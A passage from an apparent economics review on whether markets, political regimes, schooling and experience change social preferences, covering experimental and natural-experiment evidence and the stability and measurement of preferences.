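Armin Falk and Nora Szech argued the opposite in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered German students 10 euros to agree to the killing of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, so a student who refused saved one. When students decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. Other students bargained as buyers and sellers, and if they agreed on a price, the mouse died. In a market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9 per cent were willing to let a mouse die for 10 euros or less.

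The comparison is less direct than it looks because the students who decided alone chose once, while the traders had repeated opportunities. Someone who refuses at first may give in later with or without a market. Traders also shared responsibility with a partner and saw what others were doing. Competition could also explain the falling prices that Falk and Szech took as further evidence of moral decline. When there are more sellers than buyers, the price falls towards what the least reluctant sellers will accept, even if nobody's values have changed.

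Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir tested the effect of repetition. They found that people who could decide repeatedly outside a market also became less moral, and that market interaction did not add to the decline. On this evidence, Falk and Szech mistook an effect of repeated temptation for an effect of trading. Markets could still do harm by exposing people to temptation every day, but so could any other institution that did this.

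Other people's choices also affect whether someone trades. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) gave a varied sample of Germans the chance to make trades that caused real harm to others, and most refused. For a significant share of both buyers and sellers, the decision to enter the market depended on what others decided. Such a person may start trading after learning that others do, even though her preferences haven't changed.

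Carpenter designed an experiment to test whether preferences change. Each participant first made 24 choices between different payments to herself and a stranger, then played a game, and then made eight decisions about sharing tokens. She never received money from the person she gave it to, so she could not be returning a favour. A control group of 36 did the two sharing tasks without a game in between, which showed how answers to the two tasks were normally related.

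Playing repeatedly with the same partner made people more concerned for others, as Montesquieu would have expected. Market competition made them less concerned, partly because it encouraged opportunism and partly, Carpenter concludes, because of the market setting itself. The decisions that showed this came after the market game and were not part of it, so they are better evidence of a changed motive than low offers during the game would be. But Carpenter measured the change immediately afterwards, so it could have been a passing mood, and two of the bargaining conditions had only 24 and 32 participants.

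A single experiment of this kind can mislead. In *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments testing whether competition makes people less moral. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs they received and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition reduced moral behaviour by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If behaviour is normally distributed, the average person who competed would be at about the 46th percentile of those who did not. The effect varied considerably between designs, so a team running only one could easily have reported a much larger effect, or none.

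Few of these results about competition generalize to markets as a whole. The word "exchange" made offers less generous in Hoffman's bargaining game, but Marginal Revolution reports that reading phrases about markets and trade made people more trusting. Whether markets look harmful can therefore depend on which feature of a market an experimenter reproduces.

### Investors, squatters and messengers

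Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave people in England money to invest over six weeks and randomly assigned them to different conditions. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), they report that investing in stocks moved people to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality, and on policy. This is strong evidence that market experience can change political attitudes.

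The shift is weaker evidence about social preferences. Margalit and Shayo think it happened because people became more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them, which is largely a change in belief. Someone who comes to think that success depends on effort may want less redistribution while caring about poor people as much as before.

Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. The government offered to compensate the landowners so that it could give the squatters legal titles. Some owners accepted and others went to court, so whether a family received a title depended on the owner's decision, not on the family's character. *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007) reports that an index of pro-market beliefs was 20 per cent higher among families with titles. These families were more likely to think that people can succeed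 on their own and that money matters for happiness.

Most of these answers describe how the world works, as the paper's title suggests. A family that owns its home may have good reason to believe that people can get ahead without help from a group. A legal title also gives a family security and a valuable asset, either of which could have changed its outlook even if it never bought or sold anything.

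The study of bicycle messengers described earlier, by Stephen Burks, Jeffrey Carpenter and Lorenz Goette, differs because it measured a costly choice that affected another person. Messengers on performance pay cooperated less, but they had not been randomly assigned to their firms. Firms that use performance pay may attract selfish riders and lose cooperative ones, and they may also differ in how they hire or in how much riders depend on one another. To rule out these explanations, a company would have to introduce performance pay in randomly chosen branches and test the messengers it already employed.

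*A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002) presents evidence that people's aversion to risk also responds to how markets are arranged. This would be a change in preference rather than belief, but it concerns people's own income, not how much they care about others.

### How much markets change, and for how long

This evidence does not fully support either Montesquieu or Marx and Engels. In most comparisons of people in their usual surroundings, markets are associated with fairer or more honest treatment of strangers, but when experimenters create competition, people on average behave slightly worse. These findings are compatible, because traders in a village market usually have repeat customers and need a good reputation, while an experiment on competition may include only the rivalry. Marx and Engels could also be right that people help their relatives less once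 they start dealing with strangers, which a game between strangers would not detect.

The 17-point difference in dictator offers looks much larger than the effect of competition, but it includes the effects of everything else that distinguishes a city from a foraging camp. If trade and the things that usually accompany it both encourage generosity, the difference is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of markets. Huber's team measured only the effect of competition during a short online task. A working life of competition could make the effect larger, or people could get used to it and return to how they behaved before.

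Little is known about how long any change lasts, because the squatters kept their titles, the messengers were still working under the same pay system, and the Greenlanders in the market still made their living there. Researchers could learn more by following Greenlanders who give up wage work and return to hunting. If they kept treating outsiders as honestly as their own community, even after learning that their new neighbours did not, the market would have changed what they value.

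## Political regimes, schools and social preferences

People have some choice about whether to take part in a market, but a government can change the laws or schools of millions of people whether they like it or not. If the change affects only some of them, researchers can compare the two groups almost as if people had been assigned to them at random, which is why economists call this a natural experiment.

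A natural experiment can arise when a border divides a country or when a reform reaches some provinces before others. Suppose province A adopts a new textbook in 2006 and province B waits. In A, 50 per cent of pupils who started just before the change trust officials, compared with 58 per cent of those who started just after. Between the same two cohorts in B, the share rises from 46 to 49 per cent. Trust would presumably have risen by 3 points in A without the textbook, so its estimated effect is the other 5 points of the 8-point rise.

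Such comparisons depend on three conditions. The two groups must have been alike beforehand or, in a staggered reform, have been changing in the same way. People must not have moved from one group to the other because of their values. The groups must also not have differed in anything else that affects values. The division of Germany is the most studied case, and Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that it fails all three conditions to some degree.

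### Support for the state in East and West Germany

East Germany was communist until 1990, when it joined West Germany and adopted its political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used an annual survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as favouring the state. They had about 18,400 sets of answers and classified people by where they had lived before reunification.

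In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans of similar income, education and occupation to favour the state. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their answers, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

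That forecast extended a straight line through two surveys, and a third survey in 2017 showed that the gap between East and West Germans was closing much more slowly. The gap in support for state help for the unemployed was still on course to close by about 2025. But East Germans remained 9.8 percentage points more likely to want the state to support the sick. That gap had narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years and would take another 98 years to close at that rate. Among people who answered all three surveys, East and West German views had not converged significantly since 2002. West Germans had also become more favourable to state provision, which accounted for some of the overall narrowing.

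These answers are political opinions, and respondents give up nothing by stating them. The answers also depend partly on beliefs. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely to think that social conditions determine what becomes of a person. That belief can make people want more public support without making them care more about the poor.

### Gifts to strangers

Games played for money measure something closer to social preferences. *Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann, 1999) compared students in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, with students in Bochum and Bonn, in the west. Many Germans at the time believed easterners were more cooperative.

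The first game was a public goods game with 50 students in each part of the country, playing in groups of five. A player earned 0.6 units for each token she kept. If she contributed it instead, each of the five members earned 0.2 units, so the group gained and she lost. The eastern students contributed significantly less than the western students in each of the first ten rounds except the tenth. The experimenters then grouped the more cooperative players together and ran ten more rounds. In those rounds, the western students contributed an average of about 26 per cent of their tokens and the eastern students about 13 per cent.

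In the second game, each of three players had a two-in-three chance of winning 10 marks. Before learning the result, each decided how much to give the losers if she won. No loser could repay her, and the game was played only once.

| | East (Magdeburg) | West (Bonn) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 120 |
| Share who would give nothing to a single loser | 47% | 21% |
| Average gift to a single loser | 1.62 marks | 2.46 marks |
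| Average gift players expected from others | 1.60 marks | 2.47 marks |

The eastern sample had twice the proportion of economics students as the western sample, and economics students tend to give less. Among students of other subjects, the difference between east and west was still significant. Among economics students, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

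Both groups predicted their own side's generosity almost exactly. Ockenfels and Weimann conclude that the two parts of Germany had different norms about what a winner owes a loser. They also conclude that the eastern students were no less fair by the standard they expected others to follow. Their explanation is plausible, though people who plan to give little may also assume that others are like them. If the norm explanation is right, an eastern student might have given more after learning that others would give more.

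East Germans therefore wanted the state to do more for people in need but gave less themselves. These findings are compatible, since someone who considers hardship the state's responsibility may see less reason to share her own winnings.

Brosig-Koch, Helbach and colleagues (2011), in *Still different after all these years*, found that East Germans still showed less solidarity than West Germans in 2009, and that the gap had not narrowed since the first experiments. They suggest that social behaviour changes more slowly than political opinion because norms depend on what other people expect, so one person cannot change them by deciding to be more generous.

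The students of 2009 cannot have learned much from communism directly, since most people of student age that year were small children when the Berlin Wall fell. If the norm came from communism at all, they must have learned it from parents, teachers or neighbours. Becker and colleagues also report, in the same study, that West Germans who had moved east to study behaved somewhat like East German students. Either they had adapted to local norms within a few years, which would suggest that the norms are easily learned, or people already comfortable with those norms were more likely to move.

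The main weakness of these experiments is that all the eastern students were in Magdeburg. Recruiting more students there would make the estimate for Magdeburg more precise, but it would not show whether students in Dresden or Rostock would have behaved the same way.

Other attitudes show that living under the same laws does not reliably make people's values more alike. Heineck and Süssmuth (2010), in *A different look at Lenin's legacy*, found that twenty years after reunification, East Germans were still less trusting than West Germans and less inclined to see others as fair or helpful. Their attitudes to risk, however, had fully converged. Bauernschuster and Rainer (2010) found that East Germans had more egalitarian views about the roles of men and women, and that this gap more than doubled after reunification.

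### Were the two populations alike to begin with?

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had checked for earlier differences. Income per head was almost the same in the two areas before the war, and the west seemed, if anything, more favourable to state intervention in the 1898 election. Controlling for whether a region had belonged to Prussia did not change their results.

Becker and colleagues looked more closely, using county records. The Allies had agreed on the border between the Soviet and western zones in 1944, and it followed the boundaries of old states and provinces, not simply the line where the armies stopped. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 47 per cent of the labour force in the future East Germany and 36 per cent in the future West Germany. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in the future East and 25.4 per cent in the future West,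 and the Communists did about twice as well in the East. Protestants in the East were also less likely to take communion, so part of the later difference in trust may come from weaker church communities there.

The second condition fails more seriously, because about a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Wall went up in 1961. The emigrants were better educated than the West Germans they joined. In surveys many years later, they wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West did.

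Selective migration could create a gap between East and West even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that half the people on each side favour state provision, and the West has three times as many people as the East. A fifth of the easterners then move west, but only a quarter of those who move favour state provision. Support is now 56 per cent in the East and 48 per cent in the West. This 8-point gap is about half the one found in 1997. The example assumes a large difference between those who left and those who stayed, so migration alone probably does not explain the whole 1997 gap.

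The third condition also fails. The Soviet Union took 1,065 Reichsmarks per head in reparations from the East, compared with 23 in the West, and dismantled many of its factories. Nobody ran these surveys or games before reunification, and by 1995 East Germans had been through mass privatization and a steep rise in unemployment, which could also have made them less generous or more eager for public support.

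One of Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's two replies is that older East Germans, who had spent longer under communism, differed more from West Germans of their own age. The gap was between 3 and 11 points among people born after 1975, and between 21 and 49 among those born in or before 1930. But selective migration could also produce some of this pattern. The oldest East Germans had themselves decided to stay, while the youngest were the children or grandchildren of people who had decided to stay, and may have inherited only some of their views.

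The other reply is stronger. The same East Germans were closer to West German opinion in 2002 than in 1997. If East Germans had always been more favourable to the state, or if those who were not had left, those who remained should have kept their views after 1990. Becker and colleagues accept this as better evidence and conclude that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, though earlier studies may have overestimated it.

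This defence does not apply to the game experiments, because the gap in solidarity stayed the same for fourteen years. That gap could be a lasting effect of communism or could predate it. The evidence that the regime changed people is therefore stronger for opinions about the state than for costly generosity.

### New textbooks in China

School reforms allow tighter comparisons, because children a year apart in the same place can have quite different experiences. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new high-school curriculum in different years. Its aims included teaching the virtues of state-owned enterprises and respect for China's ethnic heritage, according to VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from four successive cohorts and 29 provinces, and compared those who had used the new textbooks with those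 who had not.

In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that the curriculum reform often changed students' attitudes as the government intended. In an earlier version, they reported more trust in government officials, more scepticism about free markets and different views of political participation and democracy. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

Because the provinces introduced the new material at different times, a national event such as the 2008 Olympics is unlikely to explain the results. But the students attended China's most selective university, and the government had changed the entrance examinations to match the new material, so they had a strong reason to learn it thoroughly. They may have been more affected than ordinary pupils, or better at remembering the approved answer. They had also left school at most about four years earlier.

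Trust in officials and doubts about markets are mainly beliefs about how institutions work. The study shows that a government can teach teenagers political opinions, but it provides little evidence of how much those teenagers care about other people.

### Classmates and mentors

Gautam Rao studied generosity directly in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019). From 2007, many elite private schools in Delhi had to reserve a fifth of their places for poor children. The rule applied only to new intakes, so wealthy pupils just above the first affected year had few poor classmates. Because other schools were not yet subject to the rule, Rao could separate its effect from ordinary differences between year groups. He tested about 2,000 pupils in more than a dozen schools.

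Wealthy pupils with poor classmates volunteered more for charity and gave more in dictator games. Rao also organized a relay race with cash prizes, in which pupils could choose between a faster poor teammate and a slower wealthy one. Those with poor classmates were less likely to choose the slower teammate to avoid running with a poor child.

These choices required some sacrifice, and some took place well outside the classroom. Wealthy pupils became more generous towards other wealthy children as well as poor ones. They already knew plenty about wealthy children, so a broader change in motives or norms of sharing is more likely than just a new belief that poor children were friendlier or more deserving than they had supposed. Where teachers assigned study groups by alphabetical order, pupils who happened to work with a poor classmate changed more, so personal contact seems to have been important.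 The pupils were still sharing classrooms when Rao tested them, so his results don't show whether their generosity would last if they moved to an all-wealthy school.

In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Fabian Kosse and colleagues report on a German mentoring programme with both random assignment and a follow-up. They studied about 700 primary-school children in Bonn and Cologne, and randomly chose 212 from disadvantaged families to be offered a mentor. The mentors, mostly university students, each spent an afternoon a week with a child for about a year, cooking, visiting the zoo or talking.

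Kosse's team combined three measures of prosociality, a general tendency to consider and help others. The children played dictator games with tokens they could exchange for toys and answered questions about whether they trusted people, and their mothers rated their everyday helpfulness. Children offered a mentor scored higher on the combined measure than the control group, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended. It was large enough to close the gap in prosociality between children from poorer and richer families.

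A difference that remains two years after the last visit is unlikely to reflect a passing mood or a response to the mentor's presence, so the study provides some of the best evidence that experience can form social preferences. But the combined measure reflects more than preferences. Trust is partly a belief about other people, and knowing whether their child had a mentor could have affected mothers' ratings. The dictator games have neither problem.

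Alexander Cappelen, John List and colleagues followed up children who had joined a randomized preschool experiment near Chicago at age three or four. In *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (2020), they report that, at seven or eight, those who had attended preschool were more likely than the control group to regard equal shares as fair. Children in a programme with the same general purpose, which trained their parents instead, placed more weight on increasing the total amount to be shared.

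### Does childhood matter more than adult life?

The studies of regimes and schools covered very different ages and periods.

| Experience | Age at the time | What researchers measured | Longest interval after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communism, survey | All ages | Political opinions | 27 years |
| Communism, games | Young adults in 1995, small children by 2009 | Costly choices | 19 years |
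| Chinese curriculum | About 15 to 18 | Mainly political opinions | About 4 years |
| Poor classmates in Delhi | From starting school | Costly choices | None |
| Mentoring in Germany | About 7 to 9 | Costly choices, trust and mothers' ratings | 2 years |
| Preschool near Chicago | 3 to 5 | Costly choices | About 4 years |

The 2017 German survey provides suggestive evidence that families pass on political opinions. Adults born in the 1990s were more likely to favour state support for families and the old if a parent had lived in East Germany. Growing up in the east made no detectable difference once researchers took the parents into account. However, the survey included fewer than 900 of these young adults, and researchers found no significant effect of parents on answers to the other three questions.

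But adult experience evidently shapes opinions about the state, and so does the length of exposure to a regime. East Germans born between 1976 and the early 1980s spent their early childhood under communism, so if early childhood settled people's opinions, they should have differed from West Germans about as much as their elders did. Instead, the gap was smallest in their age group and much larger among people born before 1931, who were at least 14 when the war ended. Some of those older people's distinctive views may be due to differences between those who stayed in the East and those who left, but the individuals who changed their answers between 1997 and 2002 were mostly adults.

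Nearly all the persuasive evidence of lasting change in costly generosity comes from children. This doesn't show that adults are harder to change, because no comparable study gave adults a weekly mentor for a year and tested them two years later. Children also have fewer settled habits and less choice about whom they spend time with, so the same programme may be a bigger change in a child's life than in an adult's. A fair comparison would need an experience that reaches people of all ages at once. For example, if a government assigned refugee families to towns at random, researchers could follow parents and children from the same household to see whose generosity became more like their new neighbours', and whose stayed that way if the family later moved.

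## Whether stable preference parameters exist

Following refugee families would mean measuring the same person's generosity several times over many years. People often answer differently the second time even when little in their lives has changed, so before researchers can attribute a change to a policy, they need to know how much measured preferences vary without one.

There are at least four positions on whether tastes are stable. The strictest is that a person's tastes never change. A more modest one is that they change slowly enough to treat them as fixed for a given purpose, such as forecasting next year's saving. A third, suggested by Stigler and Becker's account of music and heroin, is that demand may change with experience while the rule connecting demand to experience stays fixed. The most sceptical is that people often have no preference until somebody asks, and then form one from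 whatever the question brings to mind.

### Asking the same people again

*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews studies that tested the same people with the same kind of experiment at least twice. Most studies report the correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 if the earlier result predicts the later one perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all. In studies with at least 100 participants, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for willingness to take risks and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. The only study of social preferences that large had 196 Vietnamese villagers play a public goods game twice, six years apart, and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. The true figures may be lower, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

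Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. The villagers' choices between hypothetical lotteries in 2007 barely predicted their choices in 2009. The amounts they gave in dictator games in 2007 did not significantly predict what they gave in nearly identical games two years later. Their answers about how many neighbours they trusted were much more stable, although trust is partly a belief about the neighbours.

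Many villagers had probably misunderstood the lotteries. In 2007, 19 per cent preferred 50,000 guaraníes for certain to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, even though the gamble could not have left them worse off. In 2009, 27 per cent made the same choice. If an equal number were confused but happened to pick the better option, 38 per cent did not understand the question in 2007 and 54 per cent did not in 2009. Excluding those who had picked the worse option did not raise the correlation, but the remaining sample still included anyone who had picked the better option by chance.

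Tasks that people find easier give steadier results. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed American MTurk workers for four years. For their main measure, they used six decisions about dividing money with a stranger to calculate how much weight each person gave to the stranger's payoff.

| Measure | Correlation after two years | Correlation after four years |
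|---|---|---|
| Six decisions about dividing money | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Survey of helpful acts in the past year | 0.70 | 0.71 |

A prisoner's dilemma is a single choice between two options, and it depends on what a player expects of her partner as well as on her generosity. Averaging over six decisions reduces some of the chance influences on any one of them. Even across those six decisions, people were more consistent about whether to consider the stranger at all than about how generous to be.

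### Unstable tastes or unreliable measurements

A low correlation can mean that people have changed, or that the measurement was poor to begin with. The two leave different traces over time. Let r be the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them, and let a be the correlation between their true preferences from one year to the next. If the rest is random error, the correlation between answers n years apart is

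r × aⁿ.

Real changes in preferences make the correlation between repeated measurements fall as the interval between them grows, while measurement error lowers it by the same amount at any interval. The dictator game results in the table fit the pattern expected from measurement error, since the correlation was no lower after four years than after two.

*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) used this difference to separate error from change in a long-running Dutch household survey. Each year, people rated how much they agreed with statements about investment risk and planning for the future. For risk aversion, the correlation from one year to the next was 0.70. If real change explained the whole gap between 0.70 and 1, the correlation would fall to 0.17 after five years.

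To remove the error, Salamanca used each person's answers from the year before last to predict last year's answers, and used the predictions in place of the actual answers. An accident that affected last year's answer, such as a misread question, should be unrelated to the person's answer a year earlier, so it drops out. With this correction, the yearly figure rose from 0.70 to 0.97 for risk aversion and from 0.65 to 0.98 for patience. At 0.97 a year, true preferences five years apart would still have a correlation of 0.86. Salamanca found that both traits remained fairly steady for over a decade.

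Further tests rejected perfect stability for both traits. Those tests used smaller groups, whose estimates of *a* ranged from 0.79 to 1.17, so they give little idea of the exact rate of change.

Social preferences may change faster. In Frei's study, the six decisions had a correlation of 0.79 when people repeated them after one week, and 0.58 after four years. If only measurement error kept the one-week correlation below 1, the correlation between people's true preferences at the start and four years later was 0.58/0.79, or about 0.73. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.93 from one year to the next.

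These corrections assume that real changes last and errors don't. Under that assumption, someone who agrees with every statement out of politeness, year after year, appears to have a stable preference, and a real but brief change looks like error. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports what 2,266 people chose day by day during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their risk aversion and patience moved with the daily change in hospital admissions, although comparisons of averages over longer periods suggested stability. In an annual survey, most of that movement would have been treated as noise, which is why state-dependent preferences are easy to miss.

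A group's average preferences are more stable over time than those of its individual members. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found this with six survey measures between 2013 and 2015. A government can rely on the average to estimate the total response to a tax, but an adviser choosing investments for one client needs to know that client's own preferences, which are less stable.

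After reviewing this evidence for risk, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that individual preferences are moderately stable, but change too much to fit the standard assumption that they are constant. She proposes using psychologists' definition of stability for personality, under which a trait is stable if people largely keep their rank relative to one another. Risk preferences could then count as stable even if everyone became more cautious in a recession, as long as their ranking largely held. That definition suits a researcher predicting who will buy insurance, but a forecaster predicting how much they will buy also has to predict the general rise in caution.

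### One taste for risk or several

A parameter measured in one setting is useful only if it also describes behaviour in another. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined 358 measures of risk preference in data on 579,114 people. They estimate that real differences between people account for about 61 per cent of the variation in self-reported risk attitudes, but only 25 per cent of the variation in results from behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

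The average correlation between two measures of risk preference taken from the same people was only 0.17. It was about 0.1 or less between measures of different types, such as a lottery task and a count of cigarettes smoked. Measurement error would lower these correlations, but differences in the measures' reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well they agreed. The measures seem to disagree mainly because they capture different things. How much someone smokes was very stable, for example, but it reflects addiction as well as a taste for risk.

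Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*. They measured the risk preferences of 4,282 Dutch people in several ways and found that correcting for measurement error improved the correlation between methods. Their technique comes from *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) and relies on measuring the same thing twice. Gillen and his co-authors repeated three classic experiments and found that such a correction substantially changed the results. Part of the disagreement between methods is therefore error, but an economist who uses a lottery task to predict smoking still needs evidence that the two are related.

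### People who lived through bad markets

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel asked whether Americans who had lived through poor stock returns took fewer financial risks. They used household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated each person's average experience of the market since birth. The weight on the return k years ago was proportional to

(age − k)ᵐ,

where m, which they estimated from the data, determines how quickly old experiences fade. If m is 1, last year's return makes up 2/age of the average. That is 6.7 per cent for someone aged 30 and 3.3 per cent for someone aged 60, so a crash affects the young more.

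Malmendier and Nagel found that people with worse experiences were less likely to own stocks, held a smaller share of their savings in them, and said they were less willing to take financial risks. These differences remained after they controlled for age, income and survey year.

Much of this may be a change in belief. People who had lived through poor stock returns also expected lower returns in future, and someone who expects little from stocks will avoid them however willing she is to take risks. People who had lived through poor bond returns were also less likely to own bonds. A general fear of risk should instead have pushed people who had lost money in stocks towards safer assets of every kind, and it doesn't obviously explain why people avoided the particular asset that had done badly for them. Their stated reluctance to take risks is better evidence that their tastes changed, but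 a person who thinks stocks are a bad bet may describe that opinion as caution.

The experiments in Paraguay raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Villagers who had rolled well in a 2002 betting game chose slightly riskier options in 2007, and those whose partners had treated them generously in the trust game gave more in later games. But those who had rolled well did not plant a different range of crops, and those with generous partners did not give more gifts in daily life. Chuang and Schechter conclude that people had learned what to expect from the researchers' games. They found no clear effect of income changes or theft on any measure, though people who had lost more days to illness gave less in experiments.

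### Preferences made up on the spot

All these surveys assume that a preference exists before anyone measures it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971 by asking people about pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the first bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each, they name a higher price for the second.

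Anyone with a single ranking of two bets should rank them the same way whether choosing between them or pricing them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later repeated the experiment with real money, expecting to explain the result away, but found it again. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. People think first of the long shot's $16 prize when they set a price, but focus more on their chance of winning when they choose.

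In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on this research to argue that asking people about a preference helps form it. They also cite evidence that people come to value what they have chosen, mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. These effects may therefore matter more for an unfamiliar gamble than for a daily cup of coffee.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how arbitrary a valuation can be. They asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then gave the highest price they would really pay for each product. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost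 all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a better wine than for a lesser one.

In another experiment, students named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than those who had first considered 10 cents, so the amounts they asked for depended on an irrelevant number. Both groups still asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and an economist who saw only this pattern would have thought they had well-formed preferences.

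Later experiments found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on how people valued common goods and no effect on how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. Irrelevant numbers can therefore change valuations, but the keyboard result is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The reversals between choosing and pricing are firmer evidence, because they persisted even when sceptics tried hard to remove them.

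People who construct their preferences could still give steady answers in the Dutch survey, because it asked the same questions in the same words every year. A person may build a similar answer each time from the same question and memories, so steady answers don't show that she would give a matching answer to a different question. The reversals don't show that choices are arbitrary, either. They happen in a predictable direction, and a forecaster who knows how a decision will be presented can allow for them.

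### Moving the fixed parameter up a level

An economist can respond to all of this by treating the rule that forms tastes as the fixed parameter. In a simple version of Stigler and Becker's approach, the number of concerts a person attends in a year is

x = b + cK,

where K is her accumulated experience of music, c is the effect of that experience, and b covers everything else. Each year she loses a share d of her experience and adds the concerts she has just attended.

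If c and d really are fixed, the rule can predict how experience changes later demand. Suppose c is 0.1, d is 0.2, and a city gives a pupil free tickets to ten extra concerts in one year. She will attend one more concert than she otherwise would have the following year, 0.9 more the year after, and about half a concert more in the eighth year after the free tickets. A forecaster who treated her demand as unaffected by experience would predict no lasting effect. The rule can also be tested, because c would have to be zero if her attendance returned to its old level as soon as the free tickets ended.

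If an economist responds to that failure by adding another unobserved stock, such as boredom, the rule becomes as unfalsifiable as consumption capital. Even without the extra stock, he may be unable to estimate the rule. If nobody can observe K, he can double everyone's experience and halve its effect without changing any prediction about attendance, so he can't determine from the data which values are right. Malmendier and Nagel avoided this problem by using recorded stock returns and people's ages, which left only a few numbers to estimate.

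Policy may also change the rule. If the city made the concerts compulsory, the pupil might learn to dislike them, and the value of c estimated from voluntary attendance would not predict this. The forecaster then needs a rule for how compulsion changes c, and must check whether that rule is fixed too. Adding this higher-level rule is worthwhile only if it has predicted behaviour under a policy other than the one used to estimate it. For changes that take a generation, such as those in Hwang and Bowles's model of civic types, there are few policies to test the rule on, and German reunification, for example, happened only once.

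Stigler and Becker also thought that everyone had the same tastes. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes a test of their position by Dasgupta and colleagues, who found that risk attitudes were stable over time but differed significantly between people. A higher rule may therefore need separate parameters for each person, which would make it even harder to estimate.

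### Which tastes should judge a policy

Bowles argues that when policies alter preferences, economists can neither predict the results accurately nor evaluate them coherently. They usually evaluate a policy by asking whether people get more of what they want. If the policy changes what people want, the answer may depend on whether economists use people's preferences from before the policy or after it.

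*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman, treats what people value as something they choose. In their theory, a person can adopt a new worldview, which changes how she judges her experiences. She judges a possible future partly by her present worldview and partly by the one she expects to hold. Her "mindset flexibility" is the weight she gives to the future worldview.

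Imagine a woman in a city who is thinking of moving to a village. By her present worldview, life in the city is worth 10 to her and life in the village 7. If she moved, she would come to see things as villagers do, and village life would be worth 12. With flexibility f, she values the move at

7(1 − f) + 12f = 7 + 5f,

so she moves if f is above 0.6. (The figures are invented.) Two women with the same tastes now, and the same tastes after moving, can make opposite decisions without either being mistaken about the facts.

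The theory explains what a person chooses, but a government using it must also decide how much weight to give people's future tastes. If it counts only present tastes, it has to mark a school down for giving pupils interests they would now find dull. Counting only future tastes would let the government justify almost any policy by teaching people to like it.

The philosopher Jon Elster had described that danger in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People with few opportunities may stop wanting what they can't have, so their contentment is a poor argument for leaving them as they are. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own desires, which he considers compatible with autonomy. On his view, it matters whether the woman in the example chose to cultivate a taste for village life or resigned herself to it because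 she couldn't afford to leave.

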